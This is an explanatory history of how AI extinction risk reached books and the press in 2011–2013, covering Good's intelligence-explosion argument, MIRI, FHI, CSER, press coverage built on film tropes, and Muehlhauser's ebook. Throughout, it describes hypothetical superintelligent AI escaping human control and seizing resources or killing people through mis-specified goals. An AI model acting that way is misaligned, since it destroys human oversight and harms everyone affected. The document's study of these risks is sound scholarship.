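# AI risk in books and the press, 2011–2013

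## The idea and the organisations behind it in 2011

Between 2011 and early 2014, a small number of people tried to persuade general readers that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation. Three books made the case at length: Luke Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* and Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*. Newspapers and magazines occasionally covered the subject, mostly when reporting on a Californian charity called the Singularity Institute, its annual conference, or a research centre that a philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer proposed at Cambridge in 2012. Most of the argument was already in one paragraph that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965.

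### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park, set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than humans could, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The last step of the argument is that nothing in this process guarantees that the resulting machine shares human goals.

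Good covered the third step in half a sentence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition appears in the paragraph as reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, but the best-known academic treatment of the argument, Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), ends the quotation just before it. Good was hopeful on the whole, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

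In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined people asking a vastly intelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. It does this because its makers gave it the wrong goal, not out of malice. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* warned that an advanced AI might displace civilisation as a side effect of using the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need.

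Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" for a danger whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war does not qualify, since humanity could recover from it. In a tentative ranking of ways humanity might suddenly end, Bostrom put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might unknowingly be living in. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom.

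Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, named the proposed remedy "Friendly AI". The Institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), describes it as an AI whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. In an interview with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky 2011), the Institute's staff said that a main research question was how to build an AI that can keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal. Researchers dropped the name in favour of "AI alignment" from around 2015, according to the Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*.

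How believable the argument is depends heavily on its second step. Chalmers restated the argument in three stages: human-level AI, then AI smarter than the smartest human, then superintelligence, which he placed as far above the best human mind as that mind is above a mouse's. He allowed centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others, and made every stage conditional on the absence of "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He also granted that the whole argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems.

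Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The process runs away only if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. If *k* is one half, the sum is 2, so the machine gains the equivalent of one extra improvement and stalls. If *k* stays above 1, the sum grows until physical limits stop it. Good's paragraph gives a reason to expect a better designer to produce a better design, but no reason to expect each gain to be as large, or as easy to find, as the one before.

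The writer Kevin Kelly gave another reason to doubt that the process would be fast. He argued in a 2008 blog post that some research can't be hurried, because cells metabolise at their own pace however clever the experimenter is. Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director, replied that a superior intelligence would need fewer experiments and could run very many at once. Kelly's point seems stronger for medicine than for software, where a program can test a new version of itself without waiting for anything to grow.

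Nothing in public view in 2011 looked like the beginning of such a process. In February, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and in October Apple put Siri, a voice assistant that could set an alarm or find a restaurant, on its new iPhone. In 2012 a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples using many layers of simple units, won the leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Each of these systems did a narrow range of tasks, and none could design another AI system. Even Chalmers, who wanted academics to take the argument seriously, wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

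### What "the Singularity" meant

The popular name for all this was "the Singularity". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread it with a 2005 bestseller. By 2007 people were using it for at least three different ideas, which Yudkowsky (2007) tried to distinguish.

Kurzweil's version of the singularity was accelerating change. He argued that technology feeds on itself and progress follows smooth exponential curves, so one can predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. He expected human-level AI by 2030. Vinge's version was an event horizon. He argued that you can't know what a smarter mind will do unless you are that smart yourself, so the future is unpredictable once such minds exist. The last version was Good's intelligence explosion, a view Yudkowsky shared.

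The three meanings support each other in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099 means making a forecast that Vinge's view rules out and assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. Yudkowsky was annoyed to see the three mixed together, and more annoyed by a fourth meaning, in which some nerds await an unspecified apocalypse. He thought people picked it up from blog posts about newspaper articles. Reporters often treated these ideas, and the groups behind them, as one.

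"Singularity" also had a strict mathematical sense. AI researchers running on computers might double the speed of computers in two years. Running twice as fast, they would then need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Chalmers worked through a version of this and noted that the laws of physics would stop the process before then. He also pointed out that Good's argument does not depend on it, since machines could become more intelligent without becoming faster.

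The Singularity Institute was a charity that worried about AI, but its name dates from when it saw the Singularity as a goal. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, which explained how to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution for doing so. The Institute's first stated mission, according to the Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. Over the next few years, after the Institute had been named, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

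Kurzweil brought the Institute an audience. An April 2011 copy of Wikipedia's article *Singularity Institute* (2011) lists him as one of the Institute's directors, and he helped to found its conference. People who came to hear him talk about the exponential growth of computing already accepted half of what Yudkowsky wanted to say. The drawback was that the Institute's most famous speaker expected things to go well.

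### Three small organisations

Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. By 2011 its mission was "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and its *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as the only organisation devoted to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that it spent around $500,000 a year and that the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the previous year's income. In December, Anissimov's *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011) put the number of staff at seven. Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April, had just become executive director. Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but told the staff that he was "a pretty long way from sold" on their team and approach.

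The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a more prestigious base at Oxford University, where Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about the human future. A gift from James Martin supported both the institute and the interdisciplinary school that housed it. Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. It spent much of its time in those years on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject around 2011, after a chapter in a book that Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew too large for the book. FHI held its first conference on AI that January and hired Armstrong to work on AI safety the same year. It closed in 2024.

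The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) did not yet exist in 2011. Huw Price, Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, met Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, by chance and introduced him to the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. In 2012 the three proposed a centre to study technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks. They listed AI alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. The University of Cambridge described the centre as a proposal with a growing list of advisers, and gave no figures for staff or funding.

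The same few people were involved in all three organisations. Tallinn gave money to the Singularity Institute and spoke at its conference in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom had spoken at the institute's first conference, and Armstrong published with Kaj Sotala, who was also at the institute.

### The Summits, the sale and the new name

That conference was the Singularity Summit, which the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel started in 2006 with a meeting at Stanford University. From 2009 it alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. A typical Summit had about 25 speakers over two days. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page gives the usual attendance as over 800, while the Institute's 2011 plan gives it as about 1,000.

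Watson was the main topic at the Summit of October 2011 in New York. David Ferrucci, who had led the IBM team, spoke twice. Ken Jennings, one of the champions Watson had beaten, also spoke, and Kurzweil described the progress from the chatbots of the 1960s to Watson and beyond. Much of the rest of the programme had little to do with AI, with sessions on regenerative medicine, a Russian project for immortality by 2045 and the state of the economy. Of the two dozen sessions, only Yudkowsky's talk on open problems in Friendly AI had the safety of AI in its title.

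At the San Francisco meeting of 13–14 October 2012, Daniel Kahneman took questions on the psychology of judgement, Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence, and Muehlhauser spoke on the promise and peril of the Singularity. Armstrong presented a study of 257 past predictions about AI. He and Sotala had found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever decade they were writing in, but according to a note now attached to the Institute's summary, the findings rest on an error in the data.

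Karnofsky had noticed that few of the many impressive people who appeared at the Summit endorsed the Institute's mission. Anissimov reported that the 2011 Summit had raised over $300,000, about a third each from tickets, Tallinn and other donors, when the Institute's annual payroll was about $350,000. He did not give the event's costs, and staff had earlier called the Summit only slightly profitable.

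In December 2012 the Institute sold the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org web address to Singularity University (2012), a Silicon Valley school that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach business leaders and students about fast-moving technologies. Neither side announced the price. Muehlhauser explained that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that changing the Institute's name would end the confusion between the two organisations. He told supporters in the newsletter that twelve years of building a movement had achieved enough, and that research would now take a much larger share of the money. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

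The new name, announced on 30 January 2013, was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was deliberately bland because researchers had told the staff that they could feel awkward working for a body whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". MIRI (2013) cited the plain names of university laboratories as its model. MIRI also cut back its public outreach that year, and Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its old form.

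## How journalists covered the Singularity Institute, the Summits and the Cambridge centre

Press coverage of these organisations came in short bursts. A radio report and a magazine cover came out within a month or so of each other in early 2011, a few reporters went to the Summits, and newspapers around the world covered the proposed Cambridge centre in the last week of November 2012. Journalists repeatedly framed AI risk as a film plot, as the belief of a sect or subculture, as a side issue in the quest for immortality, or as something that worried eminent scientists. Many stories combined two or more of these frames.

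### Radio and a magazine cover, early 2011

On 11 January 2011 the American public broadcaster NPR ran a short report on the Singularity Institute in its programme *All Things Considered*. The reporter, Martin Kaste, opened with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also quoted *The Terminator*, then told listeners that people at the Institute hate such references. Kaste visited an apartment in Berkeley, and he included part of the Institute's argument by using Yudkowsky's remark that a machine might have another use for the atoms people are made of. He sought an outside opinion from Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who had co-chaired a panel of AI scientists on the field's long-term future.

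Supporters were fairly pleased with the NPR report, which arundelo (2011) posted on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded, under the title *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*. One reader thought the report took the idea more seriously than earlier coverage had, and liked its suggestion that the Institute might be fringe but that mainstream researchers were starting to think about the dangers too. The same reader cringed at hearing Yudkowsky say "intergalactic civilization" on national radio. Another reader compared the report favourably with an article by Carl Zimmer. Zimmer had watched David Chalmers speak at an earlier Summit in New York and assured the readers of Scientific American that the philosopher "was not, in fact, insane".

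A month later Time (2011) put the Singularity on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article was mainly a profile of Kurzweil, with scenes from the Summit of August 2010. Grossman asked readers to suppress their "intellectual gag reflex" and treat the Singularity as a serious hypothesis. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, called the article "generally favorable coverage".

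Grossman's article has very little about danger. Early on, he listed possible futures: people might merge with machines, live indefinitely or move into computers as software, or the computers might annihilate us. He returned to annihilation much later, in one paragraph of about a hundred words in an article of more than 4,000. There Kurzweil granted that nobody knows what an advanced AI would choose to do, and Grossman added that the Singularity Institute wanted to make sure AI was friendly. Grossman called introducing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere "a basic Darwinian error". That is a warning about competition between species, and it omits the Institute's worry about a machine with badly specified goals. He quoted nobody on the Institute's staff. He quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion but, like Chalmers, stopped just before the condition that the machine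 be docile.

Grossman spent more words on the believers than on the risk. He described "Singularitarians" as a small and intense "hive" and the Summit, where people handed out pamphlets about floating cities, as a cross between Davos and a UFO convention. He also reported critics' view that the Singularity was a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture, the evangelical belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Horvitz had already made the comparison in a 2009 *New York Times* report, excerpted in the magazine Commonweal, saying that technologists were "replacing religion".

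The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the TIME article, itself a summary, to "5 incredible predictions". The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) took the TIME cover as a sign that a fringe topic had become mainstream. If the topic had become mainstream, it was mostly in Kurzweil's version.

The October 2012 Summit got similar coverage. Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist who wrote about it in Mic's *Human Immortality*, described the crowd's exuberance and a man in his sixties who asked Kurzweil in a faltering voice, "Do you think we'll make it?" Azhar gave one paragraph to Muehlhauser, who said that advanced AI was unlikely to serve human goals by default, and that the key to saving the world was new mathematics for building a friendly AI.

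Azhar was sceptical of Kurzweil's optimism. He asked how Kurzweil could know that health and wealth would keep improving after the Singularity if it breaks with everything before it. Kurzweil answered that the trends would continue. Yudkowsky had pointed out a similar conflict in 2007. Azhar did not take up Muehlhauser's low odds, although they were the obvious alternative to the forecast he doubted.

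### The Cambridge announcement, November 2012

The University of Cambridge's press office published an announcement of the proposed centre, CSER, on 25 November 2012. Comparing it with the press coverage shows what journalists kept and what they added. The announcement was mostly about AI and quoted Huw Price, one of the founders, at length. Price said humans might end up in the position of gorillas, which are dying out because people have reshaped the gorillas' environment to suit themselves, without being particularly hostile to them. He said nobody could predict this with certainty. He also admitted that the subject could sound like science fiction, and argued that this was itself a danger if it kept serious researchers away.

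The announcement mentions *2001*, because Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on it, but no other film, including *The Terminator*. It simplifies Good by presenting him as an optimist, in contrast to people who now wonder whether technology will end humanity. His condition about control is missing here too.

The Associated Press reported the argument most faithfully. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, mentioned HAL in one sentence and then reported Price's view that the danger would come when computers direct resources towards their own goals. Price told her he was worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". She also included the comparison with other animals. Legge (2012), in *Will machines kill mankind?*, gave nearly the same account in *The Independent*, with a photograph of a Toyota robot playing the violin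 and a mention of the Will Smith film *I, Robot*.

The BBC's story used the same material with a different emphasis. *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* has a picture of the Terminator below its headline and two paragraphs on how Skynet, the computer system in those films, became self-aware and fought back. It said the scientists thought it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. In the Associated Press report, Price said it was dangerous to dismiss the concerns when nobody knows how serious the risks are. The BBC writer quoted only the word "dangerous" and added the reference to an uprising. Price's remark about machines that are not malicious, which contradicts the picture, comes near the end.

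Each retelling left out a little more. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) relied on the BBC and described a planned study of robots taking over the world "Terminator style". It left out the gorillas and the competition for resources, and it brought in "evil machines", which Price had said he did not mean. Steven Hill, a columnist who had also read the BBC report, wrote in *Robot uprising to be studied* that three of the four dangers the centre would study seemed perfectly reasonable, and wondered whether the fourth was paranoid or simply crazy.

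*The Register*, a British technology site, put "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer" in its headline, though Tallinn had said only that he felt this way about himself in his pessimistic moments. Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) then repeated the gorilla comparison and credited it to an interview Price had given *The Register*, but the words are identical to those in the university's announcement.

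Some articles with silly headlines still had substance. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* followed a paragraph on Arnold Schwarzenegger with a clear statement from Price that people risk handing the planet to intelligences "simply indifferent to us and to things we consider valuable". IT Pro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* also took its headline from a film but quoted Price directly. Techdirt's *Cambridge Proposes New Centre To Study Ways Technology May Make Humans Extinct* (2012) described the group as level-headed and noted how little fear-mongering there was.

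Supporters were watching all this. On 26 November, betterthanwell (2012), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, posted links to 16 stories on LessWrong, and another reader counted the film references in them:

| Feature | Stories out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Picture from the *Terminator* films | 8 |
| *Terminator* named in the text | 11 |
| No *Terminator* picture, and no mention of HAL or Schwarzenegger | 1 |

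*New Scientist* was the exception. In *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, Coghlan (2012) listed "robots that escape our control" alongside nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change.

The count is informal and probably exaggerates how many editors independently chose the Schwarzenegger reference. The poster did not pick the links at random and called them a small selection, at a time when Google News listed 119 sources. Two Indian newspapers seem to have run the same article under the same headline. A passing mention also counts the same as a whole story themed on the film. One reader pointed out that in *The Guardian* the film appeared only in the heading, above a sober article by Martin Rees.

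A project manager at FHI in Oxford, who gave his name as Sean, said in the discussion that CSER had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign that week, although it had no employees yet and was still raising its first funds. He was glad that the term "existential risk" was reaching the public at all.

Sean was less happy with *The Sunday Times*, and said the general feeling at FHI was that its journalist, Bryan Appleyard, had done unimpressive work. Appleyard had written that Yudkowsky seemed to think a rule against killing babies would be easy to program into a machine. LessWrong readers considered this a serious error, since Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that human morality is very hard to put into one. According to the same discussion, Appleyard denied making a mistake.

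CSER benefited from its founders' standing, an advantage the Singularity Institute lacked. io9, a science and science fiction site, announced that the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, would explain "how he plans to save humanity from extinction". Brooks (2012) still teased Rees in the *New Statesman* article *Waiting for the end of the world*, calling him a "noted doom-monger" and discussing the project alongside the Mayan prophecy that the world would end that December.

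Rees was the most famous name in the AI stories, but he seemed the least worried about AI of the centre's founders. He cared most about biological risks. When a radio presenter at WNYC Studios asked for his least likely existential risk, he said he hoped that a runaway computer had no probability at all, "but I don't know".

### Price in his own words

Two months later Price wrote *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), an essay for *The New York Times* with no film references. He describes sharing a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen and learning that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price had not seen a strong case for so much pessimism, but he also saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would survive the arrival of smarter machines in reasonable shape.

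He argues that human intelligence is the product of biological accidents and limits, such as the size of the birth canal and a brain that must run on very little energy. That intelligence is also what lets people dominate their environment. He thinks technology may soon get round the limits, and then intelligence, the one thing that has stayed fixed for thousands of years, will start to change.

Price expected the most resistance to the claim that machines could match human intelligence. Some people object that "intelligence" is too vague a word, but he replied that what matters is the ability to control the environment, whatever we call it. Others think computers will never write philosophy. He answered that an automated furniture factory could be dangerous without that ability if it made more furniture by taking over resources people need.

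Price had two answers for those who pointed to AI's poor record. He argued that the brain shows a physical object can be intelligent, so people can in principle learn how it works and copy it. He also said that anyone who thinks machines will stop at the level of a fish or an early mammal should say what evolution did next that no machine could do. He admitted that understanding the brain might be beyond us for the foreseeable future, but asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it.

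These replies make a stronger case that superhuman machines are possible than that they would be dangerous. Price relies almost entirely on the furniture factory to show the danger, and says little about why its owners could not give it a safer goal or switch it off. Still, readers of the essay could identify its argument and disagree with it, which readers of the story about evil robots could hardly do.

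It is unclear how much that helped. The LessWrong member who posted *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* was pleased to see the subject in the newspaper, but complained that the comments under the essay "all miss the point". This is one supporter's impression, but if it is right, leaving out the Terminator was not enough to make readers engage with the argument.

### How typical this coverage was

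These stories are a small part of what newspapers wrote about AI. The best systematic evidence comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast and Horvitz, the researcher NPR consulted. They searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears it expressed.

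Articles mentioning AI became much more common from late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones, and both kinds increased together after 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI also grew, to more than three times its level in the 1980s, but that rise is based on only 231 mentions in three decades. A paragraph counted as a mention if even one worker marked it as one. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, about a fifth of the paragraphs had been wrongly included.

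Fast and Horvitz give yearly results only as graphs, and the recent years they cover include the well-publicised warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, which came after 2013. They report no separate findings for 2011–2013, but they list subject keywords closely associated with AI articles between 2010 and 2015. The list includes "doomsday", "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "cloud computing". A keyword could qualify with only two AI articles.

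The study offers a weak test of the four frames. The link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, which suggests that the film frame was not taking over AI coverage in general. But Fast and Horvitz found that discussion of AI's role in fiction increased over time. They defined loss of control with the example of "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", so their figures don't distinguish stories about Price's argument from stories about the film. The *New York Times* is also a poor guide to coverage in tabloids and on technology sites. The safest conclusion is that most AI news in these years was hopeful and had little to do with extinction, and that the Terminator appeared mainly in the few stories about extinction.

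### Whether the Terminator did harm

*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, makes the most careful complaint about these stories. It argues that people decide very quickly, from surface features, whether an idea is silly, and that silliness spreads by association. A picture of a red-eyed robot can therefore lead readers to dismiss an idea as silly before they read the argument. Newspapers use the picture because everyone recognises it, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is quite different. Other newspapers copy them, and the next journalist learns about the subject from that coverage.

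The argument for using science fiction in coverage is that few people would otherwise read about the subject. One LessWrong reader said his conversations usually started with the Terminator and moved through military drones and Skynet to general AI and finally Friendly AI, with people stopping wherever they lost interest. Rees told WNYC Studios that robots from science fiction films were among the "ingredients of a good story", and that he was amazed by how positive the response to one big newspaper article had been. The Oxford blogger partly agreed, conceding that a name like "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would attract no ridicule, but that neither the public nor funders would care about it.

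Nobody seems to have tested either claim on readers. The stories suggest that how a writer used a film mattered more than whether they mentioned one. Hui mentioned HAL and then explained Price's argument, so a curious reader could pursue it. The Next Web's writer used the film in place of an explanation and so misrepresented the argument, because Skynet attacks people on purpose, while Price worried about machines that would be indifferent to them. The complaint seems right about stories like The Next Web's, and MIRI later gave the CSER coverage as a reason for doing less outreach.

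### NPR's return in 2025

In September 2025 Kaste returned to the organisation he had visited in 2011. The host of *All Things Considered* introduced his report, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, by recalling the earlier one and saying that back then a superhuman AI "was science fiction". This time Kaste used no film clips. He began at a demonstration night for new AI products in San Francisco, where the founder of a company that automated dating-app choices put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 50 per cent. The founder said he was smiling because nobody could do anything about it.

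Kaste's outside sources had also changed. In 2011 a scientist from a large company had helped show that the worry was not confined to the fringe. In 2025 Kaste reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, had signed a statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". He talked to a lobbyist about what Washington might do and to an economist about why companies and countries would keep racing. Some critics still thought the danger was overblown because current training methods might never reach human-level intelligence. Others made the newer objection that people who predict doom are advertising AI by making it look more powerful than it is.

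The story still partly treated people worried about AI as a subculture. The word "doomers" is in the headline, and the economist told Kaste he was putting off risky brain surgery because he expected AI either to end civilisation soon or to offer him a safer treatment. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had given up trying to work out how to make AI safe and had co-written a book asking the world to stop building it. He no longer had to explain that he wasn't talking about a film, but he admitted that AI had become such a normal part of life in Berkeley that it was hard to convince people they were heading for a cliff.

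## Two short books from MIRI: "Facing the Intelligence Explosion" and "Smarter Than Us"

MIRI published two ebooks for readers who wanted a fuller argument than a newspaper could print. Muehlhauser, its executive director, wrote "Facing the Intelligence Explosion", and Armstrong, of FHI in Oxford, wrote "Smarter Than Us". Both men explain how a machine could do terrible harm without malice, a point missing from many of the press stories that invoked the Terminator.

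### From web chapters to ebook

Muehlhauser began *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) in late 2011, around the time he took charge of the Singularity Institute. It was first a series of web pages called *Facing the Singularity*, and he posted the last of its 15 chapters in 2012. MIRI (2013) released the ebook on 13 April 2013 and let buyers choose their own price, including zero. By then, both the book and the Institute had dropped "Singularity" from their names.

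The opening claim changed too. Muehlhauser first wrote that machines would surpass human abilities this century "and the human era will be over". A reader on LessWrong's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* objected that people might survive and do well, and the ebook omits the phrase. Otherwise the claim is no less confident. *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* now says that machines will surpass us "sometime this century" and that handling this wisely "will be" the most important thing people ever do, where the earlier version had "may be".

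In the first chapter, *My Own Story*, Muehlhauser describes growing up as an evangelical Christian, losing his faith and starting a popular atheist blog. In 2010 he came across Good's paragraph on LessWrong. He writes that it "ran me over like a train", because it seemed to follow from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, found none that convinced him, and soon left his job in Los Angeles for the Institute. Like Chalmers and *Time*, he ends his quotation of Good just before the condition that the machine be docile.

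Muehlhauser imagines a critic who thinks he lost one cosmic mission, needed another, and so fell for "Singularitarianism". He replies that a believer's psychology doesn't settle whether the belief is true, though he grants that it is some evidence about how much to trust him. He doesn't recall ever feeling that Christ's return was imminent, but he admits a weakness for "epic" things, such as the film *Avatar*. He adds that careful readers of his old blog followed him to the new subject, and that the Institute's staff promoted him because they had seen him change his mind when he was wrong.

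The last answer is weak because people who already admired him are poor judges of whether he had become a fanatic. His candour still seems to have helped. One wary reader felt "a little bit eased" just to see the problem discussed, but another feared that people would take away the message "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!"

### Six chapters before AI

Muehlhauser doesn't define intelligence until the seventh chapter. He first tells his own story and spends five chapters on rationality, explaining, for example, why *Star Trek*'s Spock is not rational and how probability theory and expected utility describe ideal reasoning. A later chapter, *Don't Flinch Away*, returns to rationality. In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, he explains that his understanding of rationality is the main reason he takes machine superintelligence seriously. He tells the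 "atheist" and "skeptic" communities directly that the usual rules of critical thinking are only a beginning.

He gives a fuller reason in the sixth chapter, *Not Built to Think About AI* (2011). People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. He cites a 1978 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, whose subjects thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed sixteen times as many. Readers have encountered superhuman AI only in fiction, where both sides need a chance of winning. A real superintelligence would have no reason to send out human-shaped robots when it could release an engineered virus. Muehlhauser concedes that mentioning *The Terminator* may fix the film more firmly in readers' minds.

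This is a reasonable warning, but he applies it mostly to people who disagree with him. For example, he notes that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening, and concludes that they are too hopeful about AI. But the argument for disaster also requires several steps to all be true. He also tells readers that their doubts are probably biases before he shows them the evidence, so they may feel that he has explained away their objections.

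Readers on LessWrong were divided about whether the opening chapters would work on newcomers. One liked the Spock chapter enough to post it on Facebook. Another wondered how people new to these ideas would cope, and asked, "Who is this site for?" Muehlhauser promised to answer later and wished he had more time to test the chapters on an audience. A third reader thought the thousands of hours of practice mentioned in the fifth chapter sounded excessive, because he had calculated that he could read all of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality in just over 60 hours.

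The first half probably suits the sceptics and atheists whom Muehlhauser had in mind, who already enjoy arguing about how to form beliefs. Carrier, who wrote for the same audience, praised a later guest post by Muehlhauser on the Singularity as a "bookmarkable cornucopia" of references. But someone who had just read about Price's gorillas in a newspaper would have to read a long way before reaching AI risk.

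### Muehlhauser's case about AI

The seventh chapter, *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), takes its title from a party game in which players describe a thing without using its name. Muehlhauser starts with 71 definitions that the AI researcher Shane Legg collected, and combines their common features into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He then raises a problem. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve many more goals, but he wouldn't be any cleverer. So he divides by what the agent has to work with:

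intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

Optimisation power means the ability to steer the world towards one's goals. By this definition Watson, IBM's quiz champion, has little intelligence, because it can do almost nothing except play *Jeopardy!* Nobody knows how to measure either quantity on the right-hand side of the formula, so it can't give a machine a score. But it lets Muehlhauser set aside arguments about consciousness or whether machines "really" think, much as Price did by talking about control of the environment.

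In *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) he argues, as Price later did, that human intelligence is an accidental level with no special status. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 75 metres per second or less, while a machine could send them at the speed of light, about four million times faster. A computer can be as large as a building. People can barely inspect their own thinking, while a program can read and edit its own code. These are good reasons to think that machines could surpass human ability, but they don't show how quickly that would happen, since faster signals alone don't produce better ideas.

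Muehlhauser posted his chapter on the intelligence explosion, took it down because he was unhappy with it, and rewrote it. In a 2012 academic chapter, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon argued that a self-improving AI like Good's machine would have a reason to keep improving itself, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence. Vinding doubts that this would be a radical break, and cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's point that people already use their newest technology to build the next generation. Such a loop can therefore run for decades without exploding. Naam's point doesn't settle whether the loop would run much faster without people in it.

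Muehlhauser returns to the subject of religion in *No God to Save Us* (2012), where he writes that after losing his faith he eventually recovered purpose, joy and love, but never the security of a world run by a benevolent being. He used to think God would not allow human extinction, and he suspects that other people have the same confidence in "democracy" or "technology". But physics, he argues, has no rule against extinction. He is right, and although this establishes very little about AI in particular, it answers a feeling that many readers probably had.

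### The fragility of value

The most important chapter is the twelfth, *Value is Complex and Fragile*. It starts with Muehlhauser's friend Niel, who needed a bicycle the same day and asked a remote assistant in India to find one. Her first list covered the whole world. When he asked for one in Oxford, she sent expensive ones. When he asked for a cheap one, she sent children's bikes, and when he asked for one that would fit a man, she sent bikes that needed repair. People usually fill in such conditions without thinking because they share a common sense that evolution gave them, which a machine would not have.

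In the next story, which is Yudkowsky's, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes whatever outcome you name more likely. You ask it to get her out. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. You rewind time and rule out explosions, but then she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Eventually you specify that she must be sitting next to you unharmed. One fireman brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

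You could not have listed every condition beforehand, because your brain doesn't store your wishes as a list. You recognise a bad outcome when you see or imagine it. Muehlhauser concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire system of human values, and that nobody has ever written one down.

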